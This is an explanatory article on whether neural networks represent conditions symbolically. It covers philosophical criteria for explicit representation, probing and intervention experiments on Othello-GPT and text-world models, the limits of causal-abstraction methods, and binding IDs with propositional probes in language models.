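# Symbolic access in neural networks: when a model's internal state represents a condition it can reason with

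## What it means for a network to represent a condition

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each holding a number. A unit gets its number by multiplying the numbers of other units by weights, adding up the results and passing the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. A trained network may behave exactly as if it contained a rule such as "if the room is hot, start the fan" and checked the rule's condition every time, even though nobody programmed that rule. A condition is a state of affairs that holds or does not hold, such as "the box is open" or "this passage is in Spanish", and that an action or inference can depend on.

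A network that responds to a condition may or may not represent it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about this distinction long before there were large language models, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, now run experiments on it. "Symbolic access" is a working label for a demanding kind of representation, in which the network's internal state holds the condition in a form that many later steps of the computation can use and that an outside observer can verify. Correct behaviour does not establish symbolic access, as two very small networks can illustrate.

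### Two networks with the same behaviour

Both networks receive a room temperature t and control a fan, a window blind and a display with the words "It is hot". All three should switch on above 30 degrees.

Network A has three trigger units, a₁, a₂ and a₃. Each makes its own comparison, taking the value 1 if t > 30 and 0 otherwise, and switches one device. Network B makes the comparison once, in a unit c, and three later units, one per device, copy the value of c.

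The two networks produce the same outputs at every temperature, so they can be told apart only by editing their internal units, not by watching the devices. If the room is held at 20 degrees, forcing c to 1 in network B starts the fan, lowers the blind and lights the display. Forcing a₁ to 1 in network A starts only the fan, and no other single unit after the thermometer in that network controls all three devices. Faking the thermometer reading would work in either network, but it would change the temperature reading as well as the condition, so a fourth device that printed the temperature would print the wrong number.

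Network B also needs fewer connections. Suppose ten thermometers feed the system and the condition concerns their average. Network A needs thirty connections to its triggers, ten for each, while B needs ten into c and three out of it. *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) generalizes this saving. If a system knows N facts about one thing, linking every fact directly to every other takes about N² connections, but linking each fact to a shared node and back takes 2N. For a hundred facts, that is about 10,000 connections versus 200. This gives some reason to expect units like c in trained networks, but it doesn't guarantee them, because training rewards correct outputs and A's outputs are as correct as B's.

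Real behavioural findings run into the same difficulty. English allows "I know who the journalist said their source spoke to" but does not allow "who" to link to a gap inside a relative clause. Language models learn many restrictions of this kind, according to a 2024 experiment described in *Looking forward* (Mansfield and Wilcox, 2024). The experimenters concluded that abstract grammatical concepts can emerge from learning to predict words. That may be true, but the same result could come from a model with one internal marker for "inside a relative clause" or from a model with dozens of separate habits, one per sentence type.

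### Symbols and what lies below them

The classic definition of a symbol comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). A symbol is a physical pattern that can occur as a component of a larger structure, called an expression. A symbol system contains expressions and has processes that create, copy, change and delete them. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Newell and Simon conjectured that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

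A program in their tradition might store the expression HOT(kitchen). The symbol HOT can also appear in HOT(cellar), in NOT HOT(kitchen) and in the rule IF HOT(x) THEN FAN(x), and it contributes the same thing each time. Unit c in network B is somewhat like this, because the behaviour of three devices depends on it. But c is not a component of anything, so it does not meet the other half of the definition.

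Paul Smolensky placed neural networks at a level below symbols in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). Connectionism is the older name for modelling the mind with such networks. In the systems he described, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, while each unit corresponds to a much finer feature and contributes to the patterns of many concepts. The exact laws of these systems relate numerical values, and descriptions in terms of concepts are only approximately true. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), d'Avila Garcez and Odense summarize the core of this view by saying that the basic units need not stand for abstract properties that anyone could reason about. Linguistic theories usually describe computation over discrete symbols such as nouns and clauses, whereas language models, as Mansfield and Wilcox point out, compute through sub-symbolic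 interactions between numerical functions.

A sub-symbolic network can still have representations. If c is replaced by a pattern across a thousand units, and the fan, the blind and the display all depend on that one pattern, the network is still of type B. In *Mental Explicitness*, a philosophical study of what it takes for a mind to hold information explicitly, Steiner (2005) argues that patterns for different contents can share many of their units and remain distinct, as long as they differ in some of their units, their timing or their connections. It becomes impossible to say which of two contents a state carries only when both use entirely the same resources. Whether such a pattern can also have parts, as HOT(kitchen) does, is a separate and long-running dispute.

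### Where to look in a transformer

Most evidence about how real networks represent conditions comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of layers.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Its weights are set during training and stay the same for every input. In network B, c is an activation, while the threshold of 30 is in the weights. No activation in either toy network represents the number 30, so neither network could use that number in a calculation, although both apply the threshold without error.

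The residual stream is the vector, often thousands of numbers long, that a transformer maintains at each token position. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the other positions available to it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the token's vector.

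Researchers have two basic tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. Probes are commonly linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. An intervention, such as forcing c to 1, edits the activations during a run to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. The researcher may overwrite a unit, add a vector to the residual stream, or paste in activations from a run on a different input.

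### Having information and being able to use it

The distinction between networks A and B has a precedent in the philosophy of mind. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) asked what separates beliefs from the many psychological states that help to cause them but are not beliefs themselves, which he called subdoxastic. His leading example is grammar, since speakers judge very consistently whether sentences are grammatical but cannot say how they do it. Suppose, as Stich does for the sake of argument, that the mechanism behind these judgements stores a grammatical rule r, and that a speaker comes to believe that if r holds then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believes both this conditional and r is likely to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but a speaker who believes the conditional and merely has r stored will not, even though r plays a part in every sentence the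 speaker understands.

Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to any other. The stored rule can lead to only a few fixed results, and only a few things can produce it. Béla Julesz's experiments illustrate the second limit more clearly. Each eye saw the same random pattern of dots, except that one patch was shifted sideways in one eye's copy, and viewers saw the patch float in front of or behind the rest. Some state in the visual system presumably records the shift. That state can lead to beliefs about depth and little else, and probably no belief can bring it about. By contrast, a person could come to believe that a dot has moved by reading an instrument or hearing it from someone they trust.

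Besides integration, Stich gave beliefs a second mark, which is that people can normally become conscious of them and report them. An essay on the Brains blog that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines a case with the second mark but not the first. Someone can consciously access a syntactic principle and is disposed to judge it true, but their representation of it is isolated from inference. They also believe that if the principle holds then Chomsky is mistaken, yet they have no disposition to infer that he is. The case matters for language models because a model might state a condition correctly and yet fail to combine it with a rule in the same text.

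David Kirsh's *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) treats computing as making explicit what was implicit. The expression ∛125 already determines the number 5, but getting from one to the other takes work. We tend to picture explicit information as words on a page, and Steiner lists four features of words that Kirsh drew from this picture: a word has a definite location, keeps its meaning when it moves to another context, has a determinate meaning, and is available to a reader without further interpretation. Kirsh doubted that these features carry over directly to minds and focused instead on the process, specifically how quickly the system can retrieve the information or otherwise use it. His revised conditions require symbols that the system can easily separate and identify, and can read in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the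 problem.

*On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) separates experience from access-consciousness. A state is access-conscious if a representation of its content is "poised for use as a premise in reasoning" and for the rational control of action and speech. Block's main illustration is blindsight, in which patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter makes them choose between, say, an X and an O, some of them guess reliably. The information affects the guess but is not available as a premise, at least until the patient hears and believes the guess. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, so that the thought "there is an X" comes to him and he can reason with it, still without any visual experience. Evidence of access in a machine would therefore not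 by itself be evidence of experience.

These accounts overlap, and Block cites Stich for the idea of promiscuity, but they differ on reporting and on what kind of thing has the property. Stich makes access to consciousness, which normally brings the ability to report, one of the two marks of belief. Block gives control of speech the least weight of his three conditions so that chimpanzees can qualify. Stich also sorts states into a large integrated system and various special-purpose ones, while Block allows the same content to be accessible at one time and not at another, depending on what the rest of the system can do with it. Kirsh emphasizes speed, which can vary separately from integration. A state that one process can use immediately and no other process can use at all does well on speed but badly on integration.

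In *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), Andy Clark proposes keeping these two things apart by placing information on two scales, one for how easily a system can use it and one for how many kinds of use it has. The fan trigger a₁ would score high on ease and low on variety. Clark also argues that code and process cannot be separated, so we cannot find the symbols first and ask about the processing afterwards. Like Clark's paper, *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) treats explicitness as continuous, but it keeps a structural requirement.

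Steiner objects to defining explicitness by use. Isolated states inside a perceptual module seem to be physically present and to have effects, so Steiner sees no reason to deny that they are explicit. The definition also blurs the difference between information a system could access and information it is accessing now. Steiner's alternative requires only a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the content. By that standard, a₁ represents "above 30" just as explicitly as c does. I think the objection succeeds against a definition of the word "explicit", but the networks still differ in practice in what else can follow from the state. The objection is also a good reason to test for presence and for use separately.

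### Five tests

The five tests below combine integration (from Stich), ease of access (from Kirsh) and readiness for reasoning (from Block) with requirements from experimental work on networks. None of the three writers gives the list in this form. "Symbolic access" means passing all five tests, though most can be passed to varying degrees.

A condition is decodable if a probe can recover its value from activations on inputs not used to build the probe. The condition is decodable in both toy networks, since a probe on a₁ does as well as a probe on c. It is also decodable from the raw temperature t, because a single threshold on t gives the answer. The test is weak because a probe can recover information that is a short computation away, even if the network never performs that computation. The usual restrictions are to test on new inputs and use simple probes. Without any restrictions, the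 test would be empty. A network of six binary units has 64 possible states, and anyone free to assign any meaning to each state could read whatever they like into the network. d'Avila Garcez and Odense make the same point about logic in general: without a principled way of matching states to statements, every network represents all possible logical knowledge.

A representation is causally used if changing it makes the model behave as if the condition had changed. Unit c meets this test, but each trigger in A meets it only for its own device. Editing one unit at a time therefore distinguishes the two networks. Researchers who work on transformers, however, usually add a vector to thousands of activations at once, and adding 1 to a₁, a₂ and a₃ together would switch on all three devices in network A too. To tell A from B, they must also try to change one device's behaviour without changing the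 others'. This is possible in A but not by editing c. For example, an edit to A can start the fan and leave the display dark, and the network then has no single value for "above 30".

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya would require more than causal use. In a row of dominoes, the first tile knocks over the second, which knocks over the third, but nobody says the second represents the first. They hold that a true representation can occur without the thing it stands for, and that the system itself must be able to discover the mistake. In their view, a feed-forward network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old has made no error by its own standards, because it correctly registered the wrinkles. Unit c would fail for the same reason. The five tests omit this requirement because it would rule out every feed-forward network before anyone ran an experiment. A network can therefore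 pass all five tests and still be unable to detect that it has the condition wrong.

Network B does not represent the condition in a structured way. A representation is structured if it specifies which thing has which property or fills which role, and c has no parts that could do this. The problem appears if the network has to represent a kitchen and a cellar, either of which can be hot or damp. With one unit each for "hot", "damp", "kitchen" and "cellar", the same four units are on whether the kitchen is hot and the cellar damp or the cellar is hot and the kitchen damp. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. In Block's example from vision, when someone sees a red square moving right and a blue circle moving left, something must keep the redness with the square. A separate unit for "hot kitchen" would solve the immediate difficulty, but every pair would need a new unit, and the network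 could not represent a room that the designer had not foreseen.

A representation is reusable if it can enter many different inferences, including under "not" and in "if-then" rules. Network B is easy to extend in this way. A heater that should run when it is not hot takes the value 1 − c, and a warning for "hot and the window is open" needs a unit that takes the value 1 when c + w exceeds 1.5, where w is 1 for an open window. Attaching both rules to a₁ instead would make a₁ more like c, but as network A stands, only the fan depends on a₁, which makes it like Stich's stored grammar rule. A trained network should likewise be tested on what its existing weights can do with the condition, since a researcher could connect almost any decodable signal to a new output. Even c can be switched on in only one way. Typing "the room is above 30 degrees" would not do it, while a person can get the same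 belief from a thermometer, a friend or an inference.

A representation is checkable if an outside observer can establish what it is, with a known error rate and without trusting the model's own words. Suppose training leaves the threshold of c at 30.4 degrees instead of 30. Then c is wrong only between 30 and 30.4 degrees, which is 2 per cent of the time if temperatures are spread evenly from 20 to 40. Anyone who can record c can find this out. The display is a poorer guide because in network A it has its own trigger. If that trigger's threshold drifts to 33, the fan runs at 31 degrees while the display stays dark.

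Asking a system directly has another problem, which Stich noticed in people. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men found a photograph of a girl more attractive after a retoucher had enlarged her pupils, and they could not say what had changed. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, but Stich suggests that the question would then have caused them to form a belief rather than revealed one they already had. A model's answer to a question about a condition could likewise come from a computation that the question triggered and that played no part in the behaviour under study.

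## Whether the key is in the chest: reading and changing a model's record of a described world

A researcher can read a model's activations instead of asking it about a condition. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) did this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, using short texts about objects that change. In one example, a chest contains a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although this is not stated, so it would make no sense for someone to take an apple out of it next.

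The experiment used BART and T5, two language models, both long outdated. Each has an encoder, which reads the whole text and computes a vector for every token, and a decoder, which writes a continuation from those vectors. The experimenters trained the models further on texts from Alchemy and TextWorld, then froze the weights. Alchemy texts describe several beakers of coloured liquid, then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player explores rooms, opens containers and moves objects.

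### Beakers, chests and keys

A text usually doesn't specify everything about the situation it describes, so the experimenters used a concept from linguistics, the information state, which is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition such as contains(chest, key) is true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. In TextWorld, many propositions are unknown because the player has not yet explored the whole house.

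For TextWorld, the experimenters wrote the proposition as a sentence, "the key is in the chest", ran it through the same encoder and averaged the resulting vectors. They made a second vector by averaging the encoder's output at the places where the story mentions the key or the chest. From these two vectors, a trained classifier labelled the proposition true, false or unknown. The classifier was meant to be too simple to work out the consequences of the story by itself. This probe receives each proposition whole, while some later probes build it from its parts.

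The table gives the percentage of cases in which every proposition was right, first for single beakers or objects (or pairs of objects) and then for the whole situation.

| Method | Alchemy, single | Alchemy, whole | TextWorld, single | TextWorld, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on trained T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
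| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The trained model does best in every column, but for single beakers it beats random weights by only about eleven points. Many beakers keep their original contents, and a probe can get those right from the opening description alone. The whole-situation figures are better evidence because simple guesses almost never get everything right. They also show how incomplete the model's record was.

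To test whether the models used this record, the experimenters took two Alchemy texts that opened the same way but ended with different instructions, the first to drain the first beaker and the second to drain the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's vectors for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. No actual text had produced this combination, but it should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty, so a sensible continuation would not pour from either. T5's continuations met this standard 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent from the two unedited encodings. For BART the figure was 57.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1.

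The swap transferred everything encoded at those words, so it shows where the record is but doesn't isolate "empty" from the rest of it. There is evidence that a probe can read whether the key is in the chest, but none that the model uses this information, because the experimenters made no such edit in TextWorld.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Board games allow a cleaner experiment, because a short program can compute the true state after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the game of Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

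The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as A4. They included neither the board nor the rules, yet the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the experimenters chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, so the network could not simply have memorized the games.

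The experimenters then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent, not much better than their rate of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Adding one nonlinear layer to the probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent, while on the random network it was still about 25 per cent. The experimenters concluded in 2022 that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

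A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with different labels, which marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent.

The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m × p = 1. No weighted sum of m and p gives their product, so a linear probe cannot get the colour from them. It can still recognize empty squares, which make up about half the board on average over a game. A probe that got all of those right and guessed the colour of every disc would score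 about 75 per cent, roughly what the linear colour probes scored.

The "mine or theirs" distinction is also more useful for predicting legal moves, because the same rule then works for both players. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A failed probe is weak evidence that a condition is missing, because the network may represent it explicitly in variables the observer didn't test. Someone who tests only "black or white" could wrongly conclude that the network lacks a record that a linear probe for "mine or theirs" can read almost perfectly.

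Both groups also edited the board record. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The average would have been 2.68 if the edit had not changed the predictions. On boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Success on these impossible boards suggests that the network combines the values of individual squares instead of recalling positions from training.

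Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding the probe's direction vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. Changing the owner of a disc left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

### A board or a bag of local rules

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats such results as evidence that language models internalize the rules of a system instead of merely memorizing patterns. Jennifer Lin and colleagues gave a different account in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". On this view, the network has no general procedure for playing out a move, only many local rules for particular configurations.

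The two descriptions are partly compatible. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) summarize one of Lin's findings, that a neuron in an early layer fires after a move that traps discs and updates the board representation to match. That neuron may implement a narrow rule, but it changes the shared record of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which looks for neurons that follow local rules, also describes a network that first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict moves. Likewise, unit c in network B could get its value from a hundred separate rules and still control all three devices.

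But the network doesn't rely only on the shared record to make predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left. Editing the board record late in the game still worked, however, leaving 0.112 errors per position compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network therefore seems to be a mixture of networks A and B, using shortcuts alongside the board record.

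The training data matter too. Cao and colleagues describe a study by Vafa and colleagues of a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. After two openings that led to the same board, the model accepted a move in one case and rejected it in the other. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not treat identical boards differently. Championship games are less varied than random ones, and the original experiments had only about 140,000 of them, so either the lack of variety or the small number could be responsible. Evidence that one trained Othello-GPT represents the board therefore need not hold for another network with the same design.

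### Why decoding is not use

A probe powerful enough to apply the rules of Othello could work out the board from the list of moves alone, so its success would not show that Othello-GPT represents the board. The comparison with an untrained network addresses this worry, because that network's random weights still preserve some information about the moves. If the nonlinear probe could work out the board by itself, it should have done better on the untrained network than it did.

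John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, called a control task. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on labels that have the same form as the real ones but are unrelated to the property of interest. For example, the researcher could toss a coin for each word in the vocabulary and train the probe to predict the results. Because the results are random, the network would not have learned to encode them. If the probe learns them anyway, it can memorize arbitrary pairs of words and labels, so its success on the real labels is weaker evidence that the network encodes the property.

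Li, Nye and Andreas also tried to read the state of one object from mentions of another. In Alchemy this mostly failed, as probing words about the wrong beaker was barely more accurate than guessing from frequencies. In TextWorld, a probe on T5 was 93.2 per cent accurate when it read an object's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object, compared with 94.6 per cent from mentions of the object itself. The vector at "key" thus carries nearly as much information about whether the chest is open as the vector at "chest" does. This makes the TextWorld result weaker evidence of structure, since the researcher's sentence specifies which object the probe should report on.

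A probe can pass all these checks and still read something the network never uses. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT that can tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify why a move is illegal, such as an occupied square or a move out of turn. They did not test whether changing the activations the probes read changes the network's play. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes more generally that measures of information show what information is present in a system and how it is organized, but not how the system transforms it.

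### Swapping one variable between two runs

Interventions can test use more precisely if the researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might implement. For example, in one task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the network receives four items and must answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, L and R. L is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, R is the same for the second pair, and the answer is yes when L = R.

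An interchange intervention takes a value from one run and puts it into another.

1. The base input is circle, circle, star, moon. Here L = 1 and R = 0, so the answer is no.
2. The source input is sun, tree, leaf, leaf. Here L = 0 and R = 1, so the answer is again no.
3. In the algorithm, the researcher runs the base input but replaces L with its value from the source. Now L = 0 and R = 0, so the answer is yes.
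4. In the network, the researcher runs the source input, records the activations that supposedly hold L, pastes them into the base run and lets the computation continue.

If the network also answers yes, the pasted activations have behaved like L. The example is demanding because both original answers were no, so copying the source's answer along with the activations would give the wrong result.

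An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some mapping between the two, such interventions have matching effects in both. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines the strict version, in which the mapping divides the network's units into separate groups, one for each of the algorithm's variables and one for the unused units, and specifies how to read each variable from its group. Perfect agreement is rare, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of input pairs for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

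Networks often don't store each variable in a separate group of units. Suppose a network has two units, the first holding L − R and the second holding L + R. The base input has L = 1 and R = 0, which produces the activations (1, 1), and the source has L = 0 and R = 1, which produces (−1, 1). Swapping the second unit changes nothing. Swapping the first turns the whole state into the source's state, with R = 1, so the answer stays no. Neither swap changes L alone. But L is half the sum of the two units and R is half their difference, so apart from a change of scale, L and R are a rotation of the original coordinates. The researcher can rotate to these coordinates, set L to 0, leave R at 0 and rotate back. The units then hold (0, 0), and the network should answer yes.

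*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) calls this sequence (rotate, swap, rotate back) a distributed interchange intervention. In a network with thousands of units, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns one by freezing the network and adjusting the rotation until swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes, the method looks for a variable in a subspace with only a few dimensions, so most of the activation vector stays as it was in the base run.

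### Which mappings count

The search trains the mapping to make interventions succeed, so the mapping may learn the task itself, a concern already raised about probes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, then under five assumptions some mapping aligns any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. A successful alignment alone therefore doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are; that in every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states; that in every layer, each possible output can be reached from some hidden state; that the network is large enough for its units to match the order of the algorithm's steps; and that the network solves the task.

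If every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from that state and compute the algorithm's variables itself. If every output is reachable, the mapping can also convert any combination of values produced by a swap into a hidden state that gives the required answer. The resulting "alignment" succeeds because of the mapping, regardless of what the network computes.

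The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, so the experimenters tried to train one. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. Nonlinear mappings reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to succeed at the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start.

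One partial reply is to test mappings on new material. The nonlinear mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names. Another partial reply is to allow only linear mappings. These scored well only once the model had learned the task, so they seem to track something real in the model. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot justify this preference formally. A linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. Linear mappings would also miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly.

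*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear mappings and rotations are too permissive. For example, a normal English model uses "is" after both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". Suppose we add one neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. No swap should make the subject's gender control whether the verb is "is" or "are", but a rotation can make it seem to.

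Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", while the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The mapping selects the diagonal between these two directions as its variable. Copying its value from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence moves the state along the diagonal and adds 2 to both coordinates. The verb coordinate goes from −1 to 1, and the model outputs "are". The gender neuron distinguished the inputs and the verb direction changed the output, but only the mapping connected them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They report that distributed alignment search finds such features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with linear mappings barely more flexible than rotations. They conclude that success under intervention is necessary for a faithful account of a network but not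 sufficient.

The size of the mapping could also be restricted. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. Such a bound would stop a mapping from amplifying a faint signal until it looked important, but it would not exclude the diagonal in the gender example, because a rotation leaves all lengths unchanged.

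The Othello edits with added vectors are less vulnerable to this problem. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board, and the same directions then changed the network's moves as predicted. A mapping trained on the results of interventions can more easily combine a direction that only distinguishes inputs with one that only steers outputs. In the gender example, setting the gender neuron to zero in every sentence would reveal such a combination, because no verb would change. This check is harder to interpret in a trained model, because a direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" usually affects other outputs too, such as the choice between "he" and "she".

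## Who lives in Italy: how models keep track of which fact belongs to whom

The TextWorld probe was given each proposition whole, so its success did not show whether the model itself linked the key to the chest. A shorter text illustrates the difficulty: "Greg lives in Italy. Anna lives in Japan."

Separate probes for Greg, Anna, Italy and Japan would respond equally to "Greg lives in Italy. Anna lives in Japan." and "Greg lives in Japan. Anna lives in Italy." This is the same binding problem as in the example of the hot kitchen and the damp cellar. In a transformer, each word has its own vector at its own position, so a researcher could try pairing each country with the nearest name. That fails on "Greg and Anna live in Italy and Japan respectively", where "Anna" is the nearest name to both countries. The weights can't supply the pairing either, since the facts about Greg and Anna exist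 only in the text. To answer questions about them, the model must mark in its activations which country goes with which name.

### A label shared by a name and a country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID. The first pair gets label 0 and the second gets label 1, whatever the names and countries are. The vector at each word is then the sum of a content vector f and a binding vector b:

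- Greg: f(Greg) + b_name(0)
- Italy: f(Italy) + b_country(0)
- Anna: f(Anna) + b_name(1)
- Japan: f(Japan) + b_country(1)

When a question mentions Greg, the model looks for the country whose label matches his. The two vectors for label 0 need not be identical, as long as later layers can match them. (Tensor products, an older solution to the binding problem, multiply vectors instead of adding them.)

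Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b and asked for capitals, so the right answer for Greg would be "Rome". The account predicts that if researchers overwrite the vector at "Italy" with the vector at the first country of another text, say Peru, the model should place Greg in Lima and leave Anna in Tokyo. Replacements of this kind had the predicted effect. Feng and Steinhardt held the text's other vectors fixed, so the edit could change how the model used its record but not how it built the rest of that record.

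Word positions should not affect which country the model pairs with each name. A transformer encodes the position of every token, and Feng and Steinhardt altered this information so that the two names appeared to have changed places. A model that paired words by position would have reversed its answers, but the probabilities hardly changed. Changing the countries' encoded positions had a small, gradual effect, which they attribute to a general preference for later words.

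The most direct test changed the labels without changing the content. Nobody can observe b_country(0) by itself, but the difference between b_country(1) and b_country(0) can be estimated. The experimenters averaged the vectors of second countries over 500 samples and subtracted the same average for first countries, so that the content roughly cancelled out. Adding this difference to "Italy" and subtracting it from "Japan" should exchange their labels, so that the model places Greg in Tokyo.

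Without any edit, the model gave the original answers at least 99 per cent of the time. Swapping the countries' labels reduced this to at most 3 per cent, and swapping the names' labels reduced it to at most 1 per cent. If the edits had merely damaged the record, the model would have picked at random between two capitals and been right about half the time. The two swaps should cancel out when combined, and together they restored the original answers in at least 97 per cent of cases. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

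Labels estimated from one task can also work in another. Using texts with three pairs, where chance is 33 per cent, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels and replaced them with labels estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own labels, 80 per cent with labels from a task about fruit and 71 per cent with labels from one about coloured shapes, but only 47 per cent with labels from short biographies. This is some evidence that the model can reuse the representation across tasks, although they also found a question-answering task in which it used a different method.

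Binding IDs are continuous, unlike the symbols in a program. Vectors between or beyond the usual IDs also work as IDs, but when the IDs of two pairs are close together, the model confuses the pairs and its accuracy falls towards 50 per cent.

### Assembling LivesIn(Greg, Italy)

If names and countries carry matching labels, a researcher can use the labels to reconstruct the facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool to do this for Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They used texts that each described two people and gave each person's country, occupation and favourite food.

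The reader works in three steps.

1. A name probe examines each token. It has one direction for each of 60 names, computed from the average activation for that name minus the average over all names. It reports the name whose direction best matches the activation, or no name if every match falls below a threshold. Similar probes look for 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods.
2. For each country it has found, the reader computes a binding score with every name.
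3. It assigns the country to the name with the highest score and outputs, for example, LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The predicate comes from the type of word. A country always yields LivesIn, an occupation WorksAs and a food LikesToEat.

Computing the binding score requires knowing which directions in the activations carry the labels. To find them, the experimenters took a text with two name-country pairs and moved the names' binding vectors to their midpoint, then did the same for the countries. This erased the labels, so the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.5, which is chance. They then added a small vector x to Greg and y to Italy, and subtracted the same vectors from Anna and Japan. Let F(x, y) be the resulting probability of the right answer. If the model matches direction x in names with direction y in countries, F rises above 0.5.

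A label on a name helps only if a country has a matching label, so we need to measure how F responds to x and y together. The mixed second derivative, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, does this with a matrix that has an entry for every pair of directions. The singular value decomposition of H ranks directions by the strength of their effect, and the top 50, out of 5,120, span what Feng and colleagues call the binding subspace. If the columns of U are these directions and the diagonal matrix S holds their strengths, the binding score of two activations z and z′ is zᵀUS²Uᵀz′.

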